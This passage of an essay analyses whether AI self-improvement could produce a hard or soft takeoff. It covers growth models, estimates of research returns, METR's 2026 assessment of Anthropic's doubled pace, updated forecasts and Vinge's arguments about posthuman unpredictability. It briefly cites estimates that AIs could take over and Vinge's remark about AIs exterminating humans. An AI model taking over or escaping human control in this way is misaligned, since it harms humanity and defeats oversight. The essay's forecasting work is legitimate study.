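The equation treats each small gain in efficiency as speeding up research immediately, but a laboratory usually has to train a new model before it benefits. Ord calls the time for one round of self-improvement the generation time, and compares it with the delay in audio feedback between a loudspeaker and a microphone. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps.

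If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of trips can take place before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, however large, so efficiency can't reach infinity by that date. A vertical curve therefore needs a generation time that falls rapidly towards zero. Trip times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on fall too slowly, because their total grows without limit. Halving the time on each trip, as in Yudkowsky's series, is fast enough because the total stays finite.

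Ord proves that the only other requirement is that capability keeps growing without bound. In one of his examples, each trip multiplies capability by a number that itself grows astronomically, but the curve never becomes vertical because the trips shorten only as 1/n. In the other, each trip adds less capability than the last, but the curve becomes vertical because the trips shorten very slightly faster than 1/n.

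Growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity. Suppose efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. It is then 32,768 times as high as at the start, and the fifth year brings sixteen more doublings. If this pattern continues, efficiency eventually overtakes any exponential curve, but it stays finite because each year contains a finite number of doublings. The economists' equation excludes this middle class, since it allows only growth that is exponential or slower, or growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Ord thinks the middle class becomes the normal form of very fast growth once a model includes the delay.

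The accelerating example ends very differently if doublings can't get shorter than three months, the length they reach after five doublings. From then on, efficiency rises sixteenfold a year. The 28th doubling ends after 7.7 years instead of 3.8, and no doubling takes less than 100 hours.

A minimum generation time is a weaker restriction than this, because a laboratory might get several doublings from one trip around the loop. Suppose it can train a new model only every three months, and successive models bring 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 doublings. The sixth then averages one doubling every 68 hours, although the loop never gets faster. The public would see a single release billions of times more efficient than the one before. Ord's result therefore rules out infinite progress but still allows abrupt jumps. A jump that large is very hard to believe, but much smaller ones could be dangerous, and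 Ord warns that large jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the models in between.

Ord suggests a more gradual course. As AI takes over research, each loop of improvement takes less time, down to some minimum. Progress then continues at a fast but constant exponential rate, and finally levels off as the software approaches its limits. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the program that feeds it instructions, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly unless somebody also improves the model. Better training takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Vinge would probably have called that a soft takeoff, but people would have little time to react.

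### What the curve measures

All of this depends on what the curve measures. A post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, uses chess to argue that self-improvement may yield very little. If machines gain intelligence at a rate that rises only with the logarithm of the intelligence they already have, growth is barely faster than linear. Ord's middle class also contains a logarithm, but there the logarithm multiplies capability instead of replacing it, so growth is explosive.

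How fast chess programs seem to improve depends on the scale. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line, but every 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Nobody has the scale the Princeton argument needs, on which one extra unit of intelligence means the same thing at the top as at the bottom.

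The model avoids this problem by measuring efficiency, but as Ord points out, it then describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. The laboratory gets more and more AI researchers of the same quality, so Max More's objection to relying on large numbers of human-level minds still applies. Ord treats the model as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more productive. This is reasonable, but it means the equation supports a takeoff only to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, and the step to strong superhumanity needs a separate argument.

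### Estimates of r

Forethought, a research group, has made the main case that r could be high enough. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast AI software efficiency improves with how fast research effort grows. If efficiency doubles more often than effort, r is above 1, and they concluded that this is probably true now. Davidson and Tom Houlden then built a model in which r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If equal proportional steps within that range are equally likely, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 58 per cent.

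Researchers disagree about what to count as effort in Eth and Davidson's method. Suppose that in a year a laboratory's software becomes three times as efficient, which is about 1.6 doublings, while its research staff doubles and its computing power for experiments quadruples. If only staff count as effort, r is about 1.6. If staff and computing power matter equally, effort has grown by 1.5 doublings, and r is only about 1.06.

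The loop weakens if the number of chips then stays fixed. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but adds no computing power, so total effort rises by only half a doubling. This cuts the loop's strength by about half, to the equivalent of an r of 0.53, and the loop slows down. These figures are invented, but they show how one set of facts can support either acceleration or decline.

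According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, existing estimates fall on both sides of 1 and rest on poor data about research inputs. Experiments would help because laboratories have always added people and chips at the same time, so past data can't easily separate their contributions. A laboratory could, for example, give similar teams very different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

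Some economists think the recent evidence favours a low r. Smith summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit has cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. By itself, though, a rising price only shows that b is above zero, as Hanson's point about Moore's law did. The price would also rise if r were 1.5, as long as the laboratory had to pay human researchers.

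### Whether computing power for experiments runs out

In a laboratory with fixed chips and unlimited researchers, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. This shortage of computing power is one of the two main obstacles Eth and Davidson discuss; the other is the time it takes to train models. The shortage is less serious if extra thinking can replace computing power. A clever researcher may learn as much from three well-chosen experiments as a mediocre one learns from thirty. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and researchers need a large run to find out which.

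Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. This measures how easily one can replace the other. When it is high, a laboratory that can't get more chips can make up for them by adding researchers. When it is close to zero, extra researchers achieve very little without more chips.

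Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so AI researchers could keep accelerating progress even with a fixed number of chips. The other version measures computing power relative to the size of the leading models at the time, because an experiment that was large in 2016 may be uselessly small in 2024. In this version, labour and computing power are strong complements, and a shortage of chips would probably stop an explosion. Data on four companies over about ten years aren't enough to determine which version is right.

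The second version seems closer to how laboratories work, at least for research on training large models. But it may exaggerate the shortage, because more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If a laboratory can train a model of a given ability with half the computation, it can test twice as many ideas at that level. This helps only if tests at that level still predict what happens in larger models.

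Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast is popular among AI researchers, thinks AI will advance AI research as it has advanced mathematics. In the passages Smith quotes, he notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and argues that AI research also has answers a computer can check. He expects automated researchers to make progress radically faster once they match the best humans. The comparison holds for jobs like making a program run faster, where a test takes minutes. It is weaker for a new training method, because checking a proof takes little computing, while checking whether the method works at full scale may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

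If chips become the bottleneck, AI can also work on chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in software alone, one that adds chip technology, and a "full-stack" loop that adds all of chip production. Adding these strengthens the feedback, since efficiency and the number of chips both rise, but each cycle takes longer because it involves building and equipping factories. If r is below 1 for software but above 1 for the larger loop, progress would accelerate at an industrial pace, which is about the strongest mathematical case for a soft takeoff.

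### Naam's estimate

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam made the most specific recent case that the loop is too weak. In September 2026, he estimated that AI self-improvement would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

Naam sees diminishing returns at every stage of self-improvement. Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, where AI use per researcher, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), grew by a factor of 124, but experiments per researcher grew by a factor of only 1.6. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their benchmark scores had suggested. Anthropic reported that it needed more powerful AI just to maintain its pace.

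The gap between 124 and 1.6 is weaker evidence against a speed-up than it looks. Tokens are a cost, and a laboratory will use far more of them when they get cheaper, even for small benefits. Researchers may also have run better experiments without running many more. But the OpenAI figures are what one would expect if computing power limits the number of experiments.

His chart of the loop's strength links to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists. They estimate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent before acceleration could sustain itself. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive. The economists also consider a claim that AI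 has made research four times as productive, which they think is very likely an overestimate. Even if the claim were true, the gain would be only 9 per cent per point.

These numbers imply that the fourfold gain covers about sixteen points on the index. To reach 15 per cent per point, AI would have had to make research nine or ten times as productive over those sixteen points. If Naam uses the same threshold, his estimate implies that each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent, and even 3 per cent compounds to only a 1.6-fold gain over sixteen points. His gap is therefore much wider than the economists', mainly because he assumes that AI has helped researchers much less.

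The threshold is uncertain. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the nine economists called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed many things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computing power for training, experiments and running the models. They didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least certain about the extent to which better models speed up the discovery of better algorithms, which is also what Naam's conclusion depends on most. Naam calls his calibration tentative.

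In October, Naam (2026) extended the argument in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* Adding more agents helps to solve many problems faster, he wrote, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. In terms of the growth equation, he is claiming that a is small. If a is 0.6, a million times as many researchers speed up progress about 4,000 times. If a is 0.2, they speed it up only about 16 times, and with b at 0.4, r falls to 0.5. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, similarly predicts that a laboratory will get more repetition and waste as it puts more computing power and agents on a problem.

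AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem counts against the strongest form of this view. OpenAI used a swarm of about 10,000 agents on the problem, which concerned the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. So large numbers of agents can be part of a breakthrough on a very hard problem. But one success doesn't show whether 100 agents would also have solved it, or whether a million would have done any better, and the size of *a* depends on that comparison.

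Naam's estimate also describes laboratories where people still do part of the research, and the loop may become much stronger as their share shrinks. Suppose AI makes some tasks instant while people take as long as ever over the rest. Automating half the work makes research twice as fast, automating 90 per cent makes it ten times as fast, and automating 95 per cent makes it twenty times as fast. Going from 90 to 95 per cent therefore doubles the speed, just as automating the first half did. A loop that looks weak now could therefore look strong shortly before full automation. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses METR's later estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been improving at about twice their earlier pace. That estimate fits the beginning of such a rise, but it fits equally well with the kind of one-time gain that Hanson described.

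Naam replies that even fully autonomous AI would face diminishing returns. That is true, but the model already allows for them, and the question is whether r would be above or below 1. Ord warns both sides that no measurement over a limited stretch of progress can settle whether growth will run away, because the feedback loop can strengthen at the next level of ability or run out after ten more doublings.

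## How fast AI research and its effects are moving in 2026

Some measurements can show whether AI self-improvement has begun to speed up, though none can settle whether it will run away. It has apparently begun to speed up at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, whose models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before. AI probably accounts for most of the difference. The effects are much smaller outside the AI companies. Programmers are producing far more code, but finished products and profits have not grown as fast.

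### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work inside the company took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the data covered unreleased models but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

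METR's public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because bad and terrible models both score 0 per cent on a hard test and good models soon reach the top of an easy one. Their statistical method therefore joins many overlapping tests into one long scale. On Anthropic's scale, the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

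The table gives METR's estimates as Bot Mutiny reports them. The last column converts each estimate into how many months of progress at the old pace Anthropic would make in a year.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Old progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times | 24 months |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times | 16 to 36 months |
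| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 23 months |
| AECI, 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 months |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 months |

The lowest figure, 1.1, would mean almost nothing had changed. The figure of 1.4 is more troublesome because it comes from adding data. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading.

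Estimates of the pace depend heavily on whether they include unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. Naam found no acceleration in September, but that was before METR published its report.

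Readers can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is believable but also convenient for Anthropic. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

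Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress, if AI plausibly caused it, as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

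A doubled pace favours a soft takeoff over a hard one, since it brings two years' progress in a year rather than a week. It also counts against the no-singularity scenario, at least the version in which AI research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up, because the pace should then have fallen.

### How much of the work AI does

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Bot Mutiny notes that METR called this estimate substantially uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped to start it in late 2025.

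People still do the most important research. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" of this. So the speed-up has come from AI working with people, which is roughly what Vinge meant by intelligence amplification.

Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This bears on the dispute over whether a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers would run short of computing power for experiments, and suggests that any such shortage is some way off. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks, and a shortage that isn't visible when research moves at twice the old pace might still appear at five times the old pace.

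Other measurements of AI's contribution come mostly from counting code or asking people. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree, and the condition is hard to meet because AI can easily write forty lines where a person would have written ten.

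Surveys give lower numbers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants typically said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about 3 times as fast. Speed rises more than value because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Participants put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These estimates show steady growth and no sign of an explosion, but people may be bad at foreseeing one.

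Experiments would be more reliable than surveys, but they have become hard to run. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20 per cent slower. It began a larger experiment that August, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the results. More and more programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. Those who gain most from the tools are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would underestimate the benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task took.

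Anthropic has also reported that the share of its research and development work done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in five months. If the share kept rising by 5 percentage points a month, it would reach 100 per cent in about fifteen months. It is unlikely to rise so evenly, because companies hand over the easiest work first and everything else may depend on the last few tasks. But the figure measures work that a laboratory has actually delegated, so it is better evidence about the self-improvement loop than a count of lines of code.

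AI is also getting better at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend is right, the best models in December 2025 needed three or four times as much computing power as the best expert.

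This result is clearer evidence for acceleration than the code figures are. If a laboratory is limited by its chips, a researcher who learns as much from ten experiments as a colleague learns from twenty-three is worth more than many fast programmers. But eight tasks are a small sample, and someone had already decided that each was worth doing.

### Work that is hard to mark

The fastest measured progress is on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research institute, found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, but warned that all three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Developers improve models in these subjects by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is much harder when nobody can quickly judge an attempt. Epoch AI did not see the same acceleration on another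 test, where models work without outside tools, though it had too little data to be sure.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has a related problem. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and had often guessed how long a person would need for them.

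METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks, both requiring judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the "normal technology" argument, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the failures.

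AI can beat experts at choosing experiments and still fail to design one useful test. The *TasteVal* tasks gave the model a goal, whereas designing a good new test of AI depends on noticing what people don't yet know and would want to know. If this judgement improves slowly, people will remain the slow part of AI research, and progress will be fast without becoming explosive. If it improves as quickly as AI's choice of experiments has, the main human contribution could shrink within a year or two.

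Naam makes the stronger claim that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the trend predicted that the same models could complete tasks 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. By his reconstruction, the best models should have handled tasks of 26.7 hours by September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

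Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. Suppose that 15 per cent of requests are so vague or mistaken that nobody could fulfil them. AI would then have to succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, and it would manage that only on short tasks. This could explain why the horizon is short, but it doesn't explain as well why the horizon grew slowly.

Naam's data and METR's don't directly contradict each other, because METR measured how fast Anthropic's scores were rising, while Naam measured how much work AI could be trusted to finish at two other companies. A laboratory can double its pace with assistants that are reliable for only twelve minutes, provided it has many of them and their mistakes are easy to catch. Anthropic may also be ahead of its rivals, though Naam complains that it has not published data that would show whether it is.

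### Adoption and output outside the laboratories

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37 per cent of companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before.

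Software ought to show the effects of AI sooner than most industries. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, more than twice as much coding went into each release.

Some of the missing output is waiting for review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares earlier and later adopters of AI tools, using 300 million work events at 718 firms. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but their colleagues took longer to review the code, left more comments and sent a larger share of it back. Suppose a team can write 100 changes a week and review 120. If AI lets it write 250, it can still release only 120, and fewer if the new code needs more careful reading.

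These findings are what the "normal technology" view predicts, and they are also compatible with METR's. An AI laboratory has several advantages over an ordinary firm:

- It can use models that it has not yet released, and far more computing power than most customers would pay for.
- Much of its work has results that a computer can check, so people don't have to review every change.
- Its staff know how the tools work, and can alter the tools and their own working habits together.
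- It doesn't have to find customers for each improvement, because it is its own customer.

The two sets of numbers also measure different things. METR measured how quickly the best models are improving, while the Census Bureau counts how many firms use any model. A furniture maker that uses AI to write emails still counts as one user after the model becomes able to do research. McKinsey's figure counts companies that report an effect of any size, so it could stay flat even while AI's benefits grew. Profits are also an imperfect guide, because if every firm in an industry gets the same cheap tool, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

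The AI companies' own revenue looks much more like rapid growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But most of this apparent acceleration could come from the fastest-growing company making up more of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold. If two companies with those growth rates start with equal revenue, their combined revenue grows about 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though neither has sped up. By November, Dwarkesh Patel was asking why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

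AI's effects outside laboratories so far favour a soft takeoff or none. They are only weak evidence against a hard takeoff, because one inside a laboratory would not depend on how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI. They mainly show that anyone who relies on profits and sales to detect a takeoff will notice one late.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report changed several well-known forecasts within two weeks. Cotra drew the most dramatic conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), although she had not worked on the report or seen the redacted parts. Her argument is that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two:

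1. AI progress comes from more training computation and from better algorithms. Only the algorithms have sped up, so to double the total they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for doubt about how much of this is due to AI, she uses 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms need both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power has not sped up, researchers' labour has to rise by the square of this factor, or 4 to 9 times.
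3. The researchers have now been finding the easy improvements faster for months, so the remaining ones are harder. To keep up the pace, the gain in labour may have to be about 10 times.

Cotra asks readers to imagine that each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. That is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. If better models keep speeding up researchers, who keep using that speed to produce better models, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

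She calls the extrapolation naive and the tenfold figure very uncertain, and a modest change in the measured acceleration does alter the result greatly. If computation and algorithms each contributed half of the old progress, doubling the total means tripling the contribution of algorithms, and squaring 3 gives a ninefold gain in labour. If the true acceleration is METR's lower figure of 1.4, algorithms are improving only 1.8 times as fast, and squaring that cuts the estimated gain by two thirds, to about threefold. The staff's reports add little support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and thought it provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

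The AI Futures Project changed its forecast almost as sharply. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's expectations had barely moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds at that time that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. By 10 November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected such an AI to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

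They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been, about five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4 per cent. They then projected the trend in several ways to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gave late 2027, and extending staff's estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027, or somewhat later if they also assumed that the speed-up in May had been only 1.2 times.

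The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them use data from one company and the forecasters named METR's report as their biggest single reason for changing their minds. The forecasters could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong. They have also overestimated the pace of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75 per cent in July.

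Paul Christiano's new forecast is more surprising, because he had made the best-known argument for a slow takeoff. He told Patel in November that if development continued without slowing, there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year (Patel, 2026, in *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of AIs taking over in that time closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that seriously slowed them down.

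Christiano need not have given up his old argument that weaker AI systems would change the world before stronger ones arrived. Such systems are at least changing AI research. But he also expected the change to show in the economy, and so far it hardly does. Even if superintelligence arrived in 2027, the takeoff could still count as slow by his 2018 test, which depends on how quickly world output grows.

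Mowshowitz agrees that the danger is close but thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and notes that a small change in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months.

Naam draws the opposite lesson from the companies' data and thinks forecasters should rely on real work instead of benchmarks. His case is strongest against forecasts that treat benchmark tasks like ordinary research. It is weaker against METR's main finding, because he has little data from Anthropic. The easiest way to test both sides would be for Anthropic to publish the same kind of data that OpenAI already publishes.

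### Duration and warning

In 2005, Vinge described a hard takeoff as one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. The acceleration at Anthropic began around October 2025. If that was the start of a takeoff, it has already lasted more than a year and can't be hard in Vinge's sense. If a takeoff starts when a superhuman AI researcher arrives, it has not begun, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts suggest that the next stage would take months.

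The present pace is also a long way from Vinge's. At twice the old rate, a laboratory makes a little over eight days' worth of progress in 100 hours. To make ten years' progress in that time, it would have to work about 880 times as fast as it used to, which is nearly ten doublings. Anthropic has achieved about one. If each further doubling took a year, the rest would take until about 2035. If each took half as long as the one before, starting with six months, they would all fit into the next year. One doubling is not enough to tell which of these patterns is closer to the real one.

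There are now plenty of precursors. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Yet the closest observers did not predict this acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz. METR's assessment came out about thirteen months after the faster pace began, and most of its best evidence is still secret. The signs that Vinge thought would be missing do exist, but the clearest are inside the companies.

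## Whether life after superhuman intelligence can be foreseen

The measurements of 2026 all concern the approach to superhuman intelligence. A planner also needs to know something about what comes afterwards, because it is hard to prefer one kind of transition to another without any idea where either leads. Vinge often said that nobody could foresee this. Several people who took part in the 1998 debate disagreed and found things that can be predicted, though few of these would help a planner much.

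### Goldfish and the opaque wall

Vinge, who met the problem as a novelist, wrote in 1993 that writers of technically careful science fiction felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but their own extrapolations now put it a few decades away. Even an empire covering a few planets seemed to belong to posthumans, his word for the superhuman beings who would come after the singularity. He told Blaschke in 2003, in *Vernor Vinge*, that a writer could get round this with a disaster that sends civilisation back to simpler technology. His own novels divide the galaxy into zones, and the laws of nature in each zone limit how far technology can advance there.

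Vinge's main argument is that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to goldfish. He told Orban that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing in their interview. It could watch interviews for years and still have no concept of a question. Similarly, if posthumans act for reasons that a human brain can't represent, further study won't help humans forecast what they do. Vinge also used the rise of humans among the animals as evidence about the speed of a takeoff, but the goldfish argument would apply just as well to a takeoff that lasted a century.

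Another of Vinge's arguments concerns the self. He expected posthumans to communicate at many different speeds, some far higher than speech allows. Pieces of one mind could then be copied into another, and a mind could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies to critics, he imagined billions of linked processors, many of them superhuman. Some merge into one enormous mind to work on a very hard problem. They break up into "smaller souls", perhaps no larger than a human one, when that is more efficient, as in jobs that involve moving around or where communication is poor.

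This would make forecasting harder because most forecasts about people begin with who wants what. If two minds that each own a factory merge for an afternoon and then split into five, it is unclear which of the five owns the factories or has to keep the merged mind's promises. Vinge thought that even the usual ideas of good and evil depend on minds being isolated and unchanging, with only slow links between them. He still expected some kind of ethics to survive, perhaps with rules that distinguish one self from another by the speed of the connection between them.

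A single person who lived long enough would have a similar problem. Vinge told Kelly that a mind which never grew would come to resemble a tape loop, so anyone who wanted to live forever would have to keep growing. He compared such a person to a thimbleful of indigo dye, which would turn a bathtub of water quite blue and still be visible in a swimming pool, but would be impossible to find in the Atlantic. On this view, even "I will survive the singularity" is not a definite prediction.

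In his 2007 talk, Vinge concluded that a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". Yet he also predicted that AIs would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup. The host asked how long AIs would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. "About four hours," Vinge replied, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). He may have been joking about the four hours, but expecting posthumans to be wise assumes that they are not completely unknowable.

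In 1998, Vinge separated two versions of his claim. The mild version, which he thought "still very credible", was that a superhuman world would be less knowable than past eras were. The strong version was that posthumans are beyond human understanding, and he had only an intuition for it.

Hans Moravec had a view much like Mike Lorrey's receding horizon. He told Vinge in 1982, "I intend to ride that curve." Vinge granted to Orban that his own claim might be moot if people became smarter along the way, but people making plans today still have ordinary human intelligence.

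### Bostrom's three claims

Nick Bostrom complained in 1998 that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things:

- Verticality: technology begins to advance extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: somebody creates minds greater than human ones.
- Unpredictability: there is a point beyond which people can predict almost nothing.

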